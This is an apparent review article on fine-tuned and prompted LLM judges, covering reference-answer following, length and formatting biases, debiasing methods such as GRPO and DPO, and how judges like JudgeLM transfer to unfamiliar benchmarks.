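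Specialist work raises many questions that a small judge can't answer. For example, the datasets for *No Free Labels*, a paper on the limits of judges without human grounding, include a request to compare the cost, equity and consolidation methods of reporting an ownership interest in a company. A judge that doesn't know the accounting rules can base its rating on little except how complete and confident the response sounds.

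A judge model that doesn't know the answer to a question will probably rate responses too generously. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on single responses to 5,000 sampled prompts, without reference answers. Three of the judges were fine-tuned for judging and had 8 to 70 billion parameters. The ratings clustered near the top of the scale, which the paper attributes to most responses looking strong in isolation. Comparing two responses avoids some of this because the judge can notice where they conflict, but it still has to decide which one is right.

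A good reference answer makes the judge's own knowledge less important, but the judge still has to read carefully. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) compared human grades of correct, incomplete or incorrect on 330 answers with grades from two models that were given the question and the right answer. On a lenient measure that accepts both correct and incomplete answers as matches, Llama 3.1 8B matched the human grades on 280 answers and the much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 277. On a strict measure that accepts only correct answers, Claude matched on 227 and Llama on 179. Llama could tell whether an answer was on the right track about as well as Claude, but it was worse at spotting missing details.

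### Incomplete and wrong references

References can also be incomplete, giving only one of several correct answers. In tests for *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judging 624 answers against references alone produced 5 mistakes that were too lenient and 66 that were too strict, mostly where the references were incomplete. An answer that matches the reference is therefore very likely right, but one that doesn't match may also be right.

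The researchers also looked at 26 answers that the reference-based labels marked as incorrect but human annotators found factually correct. Judges with only the references gave these answers mean scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that received relevant facts from a search gave them 0.65 to 0.78. For JudgeLM users, this means one reference per question can replace one kind of factual mistake with another.

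A reference can also contradict what the judge learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* tested this by taking questions from four datasets and swapping their references in two main ways. If the reference for a question about the best goalkeeper is "Gianluigi Buffon", for example, a random swap replaces him with an unrelated person from another question, and a plausible swap replaces him with another goalkeeper. The researchers then wrote one candidate answer to match each reference, and instructed 13 general models to mark a candidate as correct if it matched the reference they were given, whether or not that reference was true.

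This design shows whether a judge follows the reference or relies on its own knowledge. With a swapped reference, a judge that follows it scores 100 percent, one that rejects every answer scores 50 percent, and one that ignores the reference and marks answers by its own correct knowledge scores 0 percent. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after random swaps, on general questions from NQ-Open and science questions from SciQ.

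| Judge | General, original | General, swapped | Science, original | Science, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 96.7 | 66.4 | 95.0 | 45.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 93.9 | 69.8 | 92.7 | 35.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.6 | 64.2 | 96.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.5 | 69.7 | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 98.7 | 91.5 | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 97.6 | 95.3 |

On the science questions, two of the largest open models score well below 50 percent after the swap, so they are overriding the reference. Their most common failure is to reject an answer that clearly matches it. Scores fall less when the swap is plausible. Qwen-2.5-72B, for example, loses 15.7 points on science instead of 57.6.

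The researchers confirmed that the judges' beliefs caused the drop in accuracy. They found questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference and made that answer the new reference, and the drop almost disappeared. The judges could follow a changed reference when it matched their own answer. They also followed swapped references more often on fast-changing facts than on settled ones, probably because their beliefs about fast-changing facts were weaker.

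Larger models did not consistently do better, and they have more knowledge with which to override the reference. The drop was larger for Qwen-2.5-32B than for the 7B version, and for Qwen-3-30B than for the 4B version. Going from 32B to 72B reduced the drop from random swaps on three datasets but increased it on science. Larger judges probably have less "knowledge bias" if the term means missing facts, but they may have more if it means relying too heavily on pretrained knowledge.

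The researchers conclude that the weakness is fundamental to current judges, but their results don't fully support this. GPT-5 loses at most 2.8 points on any dataset. Qwen-3-30B-think, which reasons before it answers, loses 7.2 points on the general questions, while the ordinary version loses 28.9. Training a model to reason seems to help much more than adding parameters.

Asking an ordinary model to think step by step has mixed effects. Under random swaps on science, it increased GPT-4o's loss from 48.7 points to 66.2. Under plausible swaps, it reduced the loss from 22.0 points to 17.8. More direct instructions to follow the reference helped under both kinds of swap, but GPT-4o still lost 34.1 points under random swaps.

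All 13 judges were general models, and fine-tuning on reference-guided verdicts might produce a judge that follows the reference more closely. Zhu and colleagues give one example, a riddle in which five birds sit in a tree and someone shoots one. When the reference says that four birds remain, JudgeLM gives 10 points to the answer "four" and 1 to the answer "none". When the reference says that the others flew away, "four" gets 3 and "none" gets 10. In the second case, JudgeLM's explanation works out that four birds would be left but then follows the reference. Zhu and colleagues present changing the reference as a way to give the judge new preferences without retraining it.

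Because JudgeLM follows the reference, it would also give a high rating to a false answer that matches a false reference. When judge and reference disagree, following the reference makes ratings more accurate only if the reference is right more often than the judge. This is very likely for a small judge with carefully written references, but less so for a strong judge with references as lightly checked as those in JudgeLM's training data.

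## What training against the biases costs

Zhu and colleagues tested their corrections one at a time, on 7B judges with 3,500 training examples, and none clearly lowered agreement with GPT-4. The result at full scale is less favorable. The table compares the plain judges from the scaling experiment with the finished judges, which had all three corrections. Both groups were trained on the 100,000 training tasks and rated the same 5,000 pairs without a reference answer.

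| Judge size | Agreement, plain (%) | Agreement, corrected (%) | Change in points | Increase in disagreements | Change in consistency (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 83.71 | 81.11 | −2.60 | 16% | +0.95 |
| 13B | 85.87 | 84.33 | −1.54 | 11% | +2.00 |
| 33B | 90.06 | 89.03 | −1.03 | 10% | +3.43 |

The corrected judges are more consistent but have lower agreement at every size. At 7B, the corrected judge agrees on about 130 fewer pairs, while only about 48 more verdicts stay the same when the answers are swapped. The trade-off is much better at 33B, where agreement falls by about 52 pairs and about 172 more verdicts are stable. JudgeLM reports its headline agreement of over 90 percent for the 33B judge without the corrections. With them, agreement stays below 90 percent even when the judge has a reference answer.

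Each judge has only one figure, so these results don't directly show how much a repeated run would change them. But the power law's close fit to the scaling table suggests that a repeat would usually change agreement by less than one point. The loss at 7B is much larger than that, but the loss at 33B isn't.

Reference drop may explain much of the loss. If its ratio of 0.5 in the released training command means half of the examples, and the finished judges were trained this way, each was trained on only about 50,000 examples in the no-reference format. Interpolating in the scaling table suggests that halving the examples would lower the score by about 1.3 points at 7B, 0.9 at 13B and 0.7 at 33B, or half to two-thirds of the measured loss. This is probably an overestimate, since training on examples with references also helps the judge. Still, part of the loss may come from learning two prompt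 formats rather than from reducing position bias. Training a judge on all 100,000 examples with swap augmentation alone would separate the two effects, but the paper's test of swap augmentation alone used only 3,500 examples.

Lower agreement with GPT-4 also doesn't necessarily mean worse ratings, because a judge that stops reproducing GPT-4's order-dependent verdicts loses agreement without losing accuracy. Human labels could show whether the ratings got worse, but the results on PandaLM's human-labelled test cover only the corrected judges.

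### Training on attractive wrong answers

JudgeLM's corrections deal with answer order and references, but other irrelevant features can mislead a judge at least as badly. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote pairs so that the worse answer was longer, JudgeLM-7B misjudged 59 percent of the pairs it had previously judged correctly. They developed a training method to reduce twelve such biases, including those toward length, citations, confident wording, attractive formatting, flattery and position.

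The method starts from ordinary preference data, in which each question has a better and a worse answer. GPT-4o then writes more wrong answers that contain subtle errors but prominently display one of the features. An example of such an answer cites the "Principles of Numeric Hierarchy (Vol. 4)" to support the claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. Zhou and colleagues instead change the prompt for position and for cues outside the answers, such as a note that most people prefer the worse answer.

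GPT-4o also checked whether the better answer was still better, which removed 11.9 percent of the generated examples. Two PhD students reviewed 100 of the remaining rewritten examples. The intended feature was present in 87, and the better answer was still better in 96.

A generative judge learns from this data in two steps. It first imitates GPT-4o's written reasoning on 100 examples of each bias. The second step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the judge writes several verdicts on the same pair, here four, and a program scores each one:

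reward = 1 if the verdict matches the label, otherwise 0, minus 0.5 if the output breaks the required format

Training makes verdicts that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If a citation leads the judge to pick the worse answer, that verdict receives no reward.

A discriminative judge gives each answer a score s, and a contrastive loss compares the better answer with all the worse ones at once:

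loss = −log [ e^(s(better) ÷ τ) ÷ sum of e^(s ÷ τ) over all the answers ]

Zhou and colleagues set τ, which controls how much a small difference in score matters, to 0.5. If the better answer scores 2.0 and an ordinary worse one scores 1.0, the loss is 0.13. Adding an attractive wrong answer that scores 1.8 raises the loss to 0.59, so most of the training update now goes toward separating that answer's score from the better one's.

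The table shows what each step contributed to a generative judge built on Qwen2.5-7B. All figures are percentages. "Altered pairs" are the test pairs after the researchers added the irrelevant features.

| Training | Bias sensitivity rate | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9 | 71.8 | 61.4 | 68.3 | 37.1 |
| Imitation only | 26.4 | 72.8 | 60.8 | 68.8 | 41.4 |
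| Reinforcement learning only | 12.7 | 71.7 | 76.5 | 76.2 | 49.1 |
| Both, without debiasing data | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 | 80.4 | 53.4 |
| Both, with debiasing data | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 79.7 | 49.7 |

With the same two training steps, adding the debiasing data cuts bias sensitivity almost in half, from 20.7 to 10.8 percent. Imitation alone barely changes it, but that step used very few examples, so the result doesn't show that reducing bias requires reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary preferences plus OffsetBias, an earlier collection of attractive wrong answers, lowered the same model's sensitivity to 20.5 percent. For a discriminative judge trained with an ordinary pairwise loss, adding Zhou and colleagues' data lowered sensitivity from 33.3 to 14.4 percent.

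After debiasing, the generative judge declines most clearly on JudgeBench, where its agreement with the correct labels falls from 53.4 to 49.7 percent. That is a difference of 13 of 350 pairs, which could be chance. However, the debiased judge also does slightly worse on the original pairs, on RewardBench, and on two other general benchmarks, RMB (by 0.9 points) and RM-Bench (by 2.5). Zhou and colleagues conclude that the added robustness doesn't reduce general judging ability, which seems a little too strong for this judge.

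The paper's conclusion is better supported for discriminative judges. With the contrastive loss, adding the debiasing data raised scores on RewardBench by 3.2 points and RM-Bench by 3.8, but lowered them on JudgeBench by 4.0 and RMB by 1.0. With the pairwise loss, the JudgeBench score rose by 2.2 points.

Debiasing may have another drawback that the bias sensitivity rate doesn't measure. An unbiased judge should do about equally well on the original and altered pairs, but the debiased generative judge scores 5.3 points higher on the altered ones. Based on the percentages, the added features change about 350 of its verdicts from right to wrong and about 590 from wrong to right. When the judge is trained without debiasing data, they change about 680 from right to wrong and about 310 from wrong to right.

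The judge may have gone from favoring features such as citations and clear layout to penalizing them. In both the training data and the test, the attractive feature mostly belongs to the worse answer, so a judge can do well by penalizing it. In ordinary use, though, these features often belong to the better answer. Alternatively, the rewriting may have made the worse answers worse in substance, but that should also have helped the judge trained without debiasing data. Adding the same features to the better answers would show which explanation is right.

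### More debiasing data, lower general scores

Zhou and colleagues also varied the amount of debiasing data for the generative judge. The last column shows the judge's average score on the four general benchmarks.

| Debiasing pairs per four ordinary pairs | Bias sensitivity rate | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.7 | 80.4 | 53.4 | 61.6 | 61.8 | 64.3 |
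| 1 | 10.8 | 79.7 | 49.7 | 60.7 | 59.3 | 62.4 |
| 2 | 15.1 | 75.0 | 48.3 | 59.7 | 59.5 | 60.6 |
| 3 | 11.1 | 72.3 | 51.7 | 57.3 | 58.2 | 59.9 |
| 4 | 11.9 | 75.2 | 48.0 | 53.2 | 56.5 | 58.2 |

Adding more than one debiasing pair for every four ordinary pairs doesn't reduce sensitivity any further. The average general score falls with every increase in debiasing data, including the first, by 6.1 points in total. This is the best evidence that training against bias can make a judge's ratings worse. If the amount of debiasing data made no difference, the chance of five separately trained judges scoring in this order would be 1 in 120. Zhou and colleagues suggest that too many biased examples dilute the signal about quality. If the total amount of training data stayed the same, the judges also had fewer ordinary pairs to learn from, which would resemble the effect of reference drop in JudgeLM.

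Sensitivity may also vary considerably between training runs. It rose from 10.8 to 15.1 percent with a second debiasing pair and then fell to 11.1 percent with a third, for no obvious reason. The test includes over 3,000 originally correct verdicts, so sampling error is only about half a percentage point.

JudgeBench scores are just as sensitive to other training choices. When Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's reasoning in the imitation step with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, the final judge's score fell from 49.7 to 42.3 percent. With reasoning from Gemini 2.0 Flash, it fell to 40.6 percent. Both drops are at least twice as large as the 3.7-point loss that came with the debiasing data, so that loss on its own is weak evidence of how much debiasing hurts performance.

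The amount of debiasing data affected discriminative judges less. The Qwen2.5-7B judge averaged 72.5 percent on the four benchmarks without debiasing data, 73.0 with equal numbers of biased and ordinary wrong answers, and 71.9 with four times as many biased ones. That last increase lowered bias sensitivity only from 12.2 to 11.3 percent.

### FairJudge's three stages

In FairJudge, training against bias came with higher agreement. Yang and colleagues built its training data from JudgeLM's records, removing low-quality comparisons and raising the share of hard ones from 6 to 17 percent. Training begins with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the judge to follow an explicit rubric.

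The second stage targets bias with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of outputs without a separate reward model. Here, the outputs are two judgments of the same answers, one that follows the rubric and one swayed by something like order, length or formatting. The method models the preference for the good judgment as:

P(good judgment preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(g − b)))

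Here g and b are the changes in the log probabilities of the good and biased judgments relative to a fixed copy of the model, and β sets how strongly the difference between g and b affects P. Training raises P, which makes the good judgment more likely relative to the biased one.

The last stage uses GRPO to reward comparisons that agree with the answers' separate scores. Judges often contradict their own scores when they compare answers. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave two shortened versions of a sentence 6 and 8 points when it rated them separately, then called them a tie when it compared them.

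Yang and colleagues measured each stage's contribution by leaving it out. The figures are agreement in percent for the 8B judge.

| Training | PandaLM's test (human labels) | JudgeLM's test | FairJudge's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.63 | 73.84 | 66.35 |
| Without supervised fine-tuning | 74.07 | 76.32 | 68.62 |
| Without the debiasing stage | 75.70 | 77.58 | 68.15 |
| Without the consistency stage | 74.50 | 76.78 | 68.85 |
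| All three stages | 76.83 | 78.82 | 71.50 |

The debiasing stage raises agreement by 1.1 points on the human labels, 1.2 on JudgeLM's test and 3.4 on FairJudge's own benchmark. The gain on the human labels is only 11 pairs, but it is in the same direction as the other two.

These results don't show that removing bias has no downside. The preferred judgments in the debiasing stage came from a stronger teacher, so the stage probably also improved the judge's ratings in general. Yang and colleagues also don't report how position, length or formatting bias changed when they left the stage out, so the gain in agreement can't be compared with any measured reduction in bias. They did find that separate scores matched direct comparisons 60.6 percent of the time before training and 65.5 percent after all three stages.

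All three research groups report a single trained judge for each setting, so losses of one to four points on a general benchmark might disappear in a second run. Large effects, such as the drop in bias sensitivity that Zhou and colleagues found with both kinds of judge, would probably remain.

### Prompts that trade one bias for another

Prompting can also reduce bias. Soumik compared nine prompting strategies, including a plain prompt as the baseline, on five general judges. The others included scoring rubrics, step-by-step reasoning, repeated votes and judging each pair in both orders. A combined strategy asked for rubric scores and step-by-step reasoning in one prompt, and ran that prompt on each pair in both orders.

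Step-by-step reasoning weakened the preference for Markdown in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, but some judges came to favor longer answers more. Soumik tested length bias on 50 pairs in which one answer was mostly an expansion of the other with filler:

length bias = share of verdicts for the longer answer − share for the shorter answer

| Judge | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Combined strategy |
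|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |

With the combined strategy, Llama's style bias fell from 0.40 to 0.35 while its length bias rose from 0.44 to 0.56. Both changes could be chance, since a change of 0.12 on 50 pairs could come from only six verdicts. GPT-4o's shift of 0.30 under step-by-step reasoning is less likely to be chance. It may occur because a judge that lists each answer's merits lists more for the longer one, but Soumik didn't test this.

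Ratings can also improve without a reduction in bias. The combined strategy raised Claude's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench from 58.0 to 69.5 percent, the largest gain in the study, while Claude's style bias rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73.

Judging each pair in both orders has a different drawback, since it can lower a judge's agreement with the benchmark labels. Soumik kept a verdict only if it was the same in both orders, and otherwise recorded a tie. On MT-Bench, where people had labelled 24 percent of the pairs as ties, Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement rose from 63.5 to 68.2 percent. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially attractive, agreement fell from 83.5 to 76.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 73.4 to 62.3 for GPT-4o and from 66.5 to 60.0 for Llama. These three drops remained statistically significant after Soumik corrected for testing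 20 combinations of judge and strategy.

The losses occur when a judge picks the right answer in one order and the wrong one in the other. The strategy then records a tie, which is always wrong on LLMBar, whereas judging once in a random order would be right half the time. Zhu and colleagues object to the strategy because it doubles the time needed and does not make the judge itself more reliable.

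## Fine-tuned judges on tasks unlike their training data

JudgeLM's test closely resembles its training data, with the same kinds of questions, answering models and prompts, and the same teacher model. A judge could do well on such a test by learning patterns that don't hold on other data.

Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turns a general language model into a classifier for one task, which works well on cases like its training examples and poorly on others.

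### Judges on one another's tests

The table shows how four fine-tuned judges performed on one another's test sets. JudgeLM-7B, PandaLM-7B and Auto-J-13B learned to compare two answers, while Prometheus-13B learned to score one answer at a time. The first three columns show percentage agreement with each test's labels. The last shows correlation with GPT-4's scores, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

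| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.39 | 68.17 | 45.3 | 0.398 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.44 | 68.97 | 40.0 | 0.417 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.79 | 72.17 | 53.6 | 0.614 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.58 | 29.03 | 16.2 | 0.864 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 79.23 | 75.97 | 57.0 | 0.734 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 84.24 | 75.78 | 56.9 | 0.742 |

JudgeLM-7B comes within 2 points of GPT-4 on JudgeLM's own test but trails it by 7.6 points on PandaLM's and 11.6 on Auto-J's. Prometheus beats GPT-4 at scoring single answers but fails when asked to compare two. It does better when it scores each answer separately and the higher-scoring answer is chosen, but still reaches only 54.24 percent on JudgeLM's test. On MT-Bench, where the judge must follow a conversation over several turns, the four fine-tuned judges score between 48.7 and 55.2 percent,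 while GPT-4 scores 66.9.

The same table also shows that fine-tuned judges keep some skill when a new task has the same form as the old one. JudgeLM-7B never trained on PandaLM's data, yet on PandaLM's test it gets only eight fewer of the 999 pairs right than PandaLM itself, and Auto-J beats them both. The judges fail most clearly when the form changes from comparing answers to scoring them, or the reverse.

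Zhu and colleagues say that JudgeLM generalizes, and they also tested it on benchmarks for toxic chat, reward models and answers about images. Their best evidence is PandaLM's human-labelled test, where the 33B judge scored 75.18 percent without further training. They reported that it beat GPT-4, which scored 66.47 percent, but that lead disappears in the table above because Huang and colleagues ran a later version of GPT-4 and got 75.78 percent. Roughly matching GPT-4 on another group's test is still a good result for a 33B judge, and Huang and colleagues tested JudgeLM only at 7B.

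### Attractive wrong answers and special criteria

JudgeLM-7B does much worse on LLMBar, which pairs a correct answer with a superficially attractive wrong one. It is right on 62.0 percent of the ordinary pairs, and GPT-4 on 93.5 percent. On the four sets of deliberately misleading pairs, JudgeLM-7B scores between 23.1 and 46.8 percent, and GPT-4 between 64.2 and 76.6 percent. PandaLM and Auto-J do about as badly as JudgeLM. Guessing would give 50 percent, so unless many of these verdicts were ties, polish or length leads the judges to pick the wrong answer more often than the right one.

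Sometimes a developer wants a judge to consider only one quality, such as safety. On SALAD-Bench, where judges pick the safer of two answers, JudgeLM-7B scores 82.45 percent, GPT-3.5 95.54 and GPT-4 98.75. Huang and colleagues also tested Auto-J and Prometheus with their original, general prompts in place of prompts about the specific quality. They report that performance stayed roughly the same and conclude that the judges had lost the ability to follow new instructions. This fits their tests of factual accuracy and toxicity, where the change moved Auto-J's accuracy by less than 1.5 points. But on safety, the specific prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.77 to 86.88 percent, so it had evidently kept some of that ability.

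When Huang and colleagues asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to give reasons before the verdict, both kept to their old output format. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM-7B's agreement on PandaLM's test from 68.17 to 41.14 percent. Huang and colleagues say both techniques improve commercial models by a large margin. GPT-3.5 did improve on PandaLM's test, but GPT-4 gained only 1.3 points from reasoning first and lost 10.9 from the worked examples, a much smaller drop than JudgeLM-7B's.

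Retraining the 7B judge to write its reasons first barely changed agreement on JudgeLM's own test (82.74 percent without reasons, 82.26 with them), but lowered accuracy on SALAD-Bench from 85.57 to 75.15 percent. Using reasons written by o1-preview, a stronger OpenAI model, lowered both figures further.

### Is the judge only a classifier?

The most direct test of the argument compares three kinds of model trained on the same judgments. The first is Vicuna-7B writing its verdict as text, as JudgeLM does. The second is Vicuna-7B with its text output replaced by a layer that only picks a verdict or a score. The third is DeBERTa, an older type of language model that is suited to classifying text and is about a twentieth of Vicuna's size. A separate copy of each was trained on each of the four judges' data and tested on the matching test set.

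| Model | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, writing | 82.44 | 72.37 | 47.6 | 0.826 |
| Vicuna-7B, classifying | 82.16 | 70.87 | 46.8 | 0.846 |
| DeBERTa, classifying | 81.30 | 72.27 | 31.7 | 0.835 |

DeBERTa nearly matches the much larger Vicuna model everywhere except on Auto-J's test, where many examples are probably too long for it. If a small classifier can judge almost as well, the 7B judge probably makes little use of its broader abilities. In an earlier version of the paper, Huang and colleagues also tested a DeBERTa judge on LLMBar, where it matched JudgeLM-7B on the ordinary pairs and beat it on all four misleading sets.

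Huang and colleagues point out that the three models' verdicts are much closer to one another's than to GPT-4's. On JudgeLM's test, the F1 overlap is 83 to 85 percent among the three models and about 65 percent with GPT-4. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because models that learn from the same labels should agree with one another whether they have learned a shallow pattern or a good general standard.

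Going from 7B to 33B removed 39 percent of JudgeLM's disagreements with GPT-4, so model size clearly matters even on its own test set. This result is harder to fit into the argument, because the bigger judge might be a better classifier for the same task or might keep more of its general ability. Running JudgeLM-33B on LLMBar and SALAD-Bench would help to show which. Describing the 7B judges as classifiers for one task is fair, if slightly exaggerated.

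A judge's own uncertainty can help to show when a case is unfamiliar. At each step, a language model assigns a probability p to every possible next token, and the spread of those probabilities is their entropy:

entropy = −sum of p × log p over all possible tokens

Low average entropy means that, at most steps, the judge gave one token a much higher probability than the others. In the earlier version, Huang and colleagues kept JudgeLM-7B's verdicts on the half of each test where it was more confident and sent the other half to GPT-4. They measured confidence by comparing the judge's entropy with its base model's, to isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Accuracy rose from 82.81 to 96.35 percent on SALAD-Bench and from 68.17 to 75.08 percent on PandaLM's test, close to GPT-4's results at half the cost. Sending a random half to GPT-4 should have given about 90.8 and 72.0 percent, so choosing by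 confidence added 5.6 and 3.1 points.

### Existing judges on JudgeBiasBench

JudgeBiasBench, a test set by Zhou and colleagues, shows in more detail what misleads these judges. It covers the twelve biases that Zhou and colleagues' training method targets, using pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people chose the better answer. Seven of the biases concern the writing, such as its length, formatting or emotional tone. For these, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, weakening the feature in the better one and adding it to the worse one.

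The other five changes leave the wording of the answers alone or add only a short opening. One swaps the order of the answers, another tells the judge that most people prefer the worse answer, and a third inserts "wait, wait, wait" between the answers, as if the second corrected the first. The last two open the better answer with a statement of the writer's gender or race. Zhou and colleagues then had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check the rewritten answers and those with added openings. They dropped pairs in which it no longer preferred the better answer, leaving 4,504 pairs.

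The table shows accuracy before and after the change, then the bias sensitivity rate overall and for three of the biases, all in percent. "Beauty" means attractive formatting.

| Judge | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, altered | Sensitivity, overall | Length | Beauty | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-tuned* | | | | | | |
| JudgeLM-7B | 53.4 | 42.7 | 31.6 | 59.1 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Auto-J-13B | 65.6 | 44.5 | 38.5 | 73.8 | 61.9 | 15.5 |
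| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 66.1 | 46.1 | 42.4 | 51.2 | 53.2 | 30.8 |
| Selene-1-Mini (8B) | 75.2 | 60.8 | 23.9 | 23.9 | 47.9 | 15.1 |
| *Prompted only* | | | | | | |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.1 | 47.6 | 35.2 | 66.0 | 41.1 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 | 36.2 | 42.2 | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9 | 81.8 | 10.2 | 11.2 | 22.1 | 9.6 |

JudgeLM-7B agreed with GPT-4 on more than 80 percent of its own test set, but on tasks unlike its training data it picks the answer people preferred only 53.4 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model of the same size with no training as a judge, is more accurate and less sensitive to bias. Zhou and colleagues conclude that general models are more robust and that current fine-tuning may encourage judges to rely on superficial features.

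The comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning is the cause, because the judges also have different base models. JudgeLM is built on Vicuna, a 2023 model much older than Qwen2.5. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is closer to JudgeLM in age, wasn't trained as a judge but is more sensitive to bias than JudgeLM. Selene-1-Mini, built on the newer Llama 3.1, is more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B and less sensitive to bias overall.

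The only comparison that keeps the base model fixed favors fine-tuning. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B as a judge without any debiasing data, its sensitivity fell from 26.9 to 20.7 percent. This shows that training a model to judge doesn't necessarily make it more biased. JudgeLM's method still might, because Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning and JudgeLM did not.

JudgeLM's very low accuracy may also depend on how the benchmark counts ties. JudgeLM can declare a tie, but every pair in the benchmark has a winner. Suppose a judge declares a tie on a fifth of the pairs, picks the right answer on two-thirds of the rest, and gets no credit for ties. Its accuracy would be 53.3 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, even though it does well above chance when it picks a winner. Ties would also affect the sensitivity rate, because a correct verdict that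 turned into a tie would count as spoiled.

The order of the answers also affects the comparison between Qwen2.5-7B and JudgeLM. In the original pairs for two of the twelve biases, position and "wait, wait, wait", the better answer always comes first. Qwen2.5-7B scores 85.6 and 88.2 percent on those two sets but no more than 73.4 on any other, so a bias toward the first answer probably inflates its overall accuracy. Without the two sets, its accuracy is 67.5 percent and JudgeLM's is 53.9, which narrows the gap from 18.4 points to 13.6.

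JudgeLM-7B compares better on the drop in accuracy, which also counts verdicts that the added features corrected. Its accuracy fell by 10.7 points, about the same as Qwen2.5-7B's (10.4) and less than Selene-1-Mini's (14.4). This only partly counts in its favor, because it had fewer correct verdicts to lose. Its main problem on this benchmark is that it often misses the better answer even without a misleading feature.

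Five of the researchers behind JudgeBiasBench also worked on the study by Huang and colleagues, so the two results aren't fully independent. They show that a small judge from 2023 transfers poorly, but neither study includes JudgeLM-13B or JudgeLM-33B, so they don't show how much a larger judge would improve.

Later developers have tried to make fine-tuned judges less rigid. *Praetor* (2025) describes a judge that accepts different criteria for each example and outperformed earlier judges on several benchmarks.

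### Newer answers and unseen questions

The models that a judge has to rate keep changing, even if the task stays the same. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a judge trained on older models' answers rates newer models' answers. The experiments used competition math problems and, in a second set, exam questions from many subjects. Each pair of answers came from the same model, one correct and one incorrect, so the judge couldn't pick the correct answer by recognizing which model wrote it.

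Singh and colleagues trained judges on answers either from older models, which solved 17 to 26 percent of the math problems, or from newer ones, which solved 42 to 50 percent. Both groups answered the same questions. GPT-4o supplied the training judgments, which the researchers sorted into good and bad by checking them against the known solutions. They then tested the judges on either new answers to the training questions or answers to questions the judges had never seen.

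The table shows math results for judges built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained with a mix of imitation and DPO. A verdict counts only if it is right in both orders.

| Training | Seen questions, older answers | Seen questions, newer answers | Unseen questions, older answers | Unseen questions, newer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.44 | 28.41 | 30.79 | 27.76 |
| On older answers | 63.40 | 60.48 | 58.47 | 55.29 |
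| On newer answers | 61.72 | 65.15 | 57.60 | 59.27 |

On unseen questions, the judge trained on older models' answers scores 3.18 points lower on newer models' answers than on older ones. Singh and colleagues found such a drop with all three base models and all three training methods, and conclude that fine-tuned judges struggle with newer models' answers. But the untrained model drops almost as much (3.03 points), so the newer answers seem to be harder for any model to judge, probably because a stronger model's mistakes are less obvious.

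Retraining gives a better estimate of how much training on older answers lowers a judge's score. On newer answers to unseen questions, the judge trained on newer answers scores 3.98 points higher than the one trained on older answers. It scores only 0.87 points lower on older answers, so a developer could replace the old judge with little harm. The benefit depends on the training method. For the same base model, retraining gained 6.97 points with DPO alone but only 0.30 with imitation alone, the method closest to JudgeLM's.

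Unseen questions cause a similar loss. The judge trained on newer answers scores 5.88 points lower on unseen questions than on questions from its training set, while the untrained model scores 0.65 points lower. Most of that gap must come from the judge having seen the training questions before, even though the answers were new. A benchmark that reuses training questions will therefore overstate how well a judge does on new ones.

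These losses are small compared with the gains from training. Even the judge trained on older answers scores almost twice as high as the untrained model on newer answers to unseen questions (55.29 against 27.76 percent). Judging skill can therefore carry over to new questions and to answers from new models, at least within competition math. The failures Huang and colleagues found involved larger changes, such as a different form of judgment or different criteria for a good answer.

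A larger judge didn't hold up better on answers newer than its training data. Retraining on newer answers with DPO improved Mistral-24B by 7.6 points and Ministral-8B by 4.3, and Mistral-24B also had the largest drop on unseen questions with every training method. These base models differ in more than size, so this is only weak evidence about scale, but it gives no reason to expect larger judges to stop needing fresh data. The losses on the exam questions went in the same direction but were smaller.

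Judges trained on older answers may not need to be retrained from scratch. Singh and colleagues gave such judges one more pass of DPO on newer answers. For Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, this brought nearly all the benefit of full retraining on newer answers. On older answers, the updated Mistral-24B and Llama 3.1 8B judges did better than versions trained only on newer answers, but the updated Ministral-8B judge did worse.

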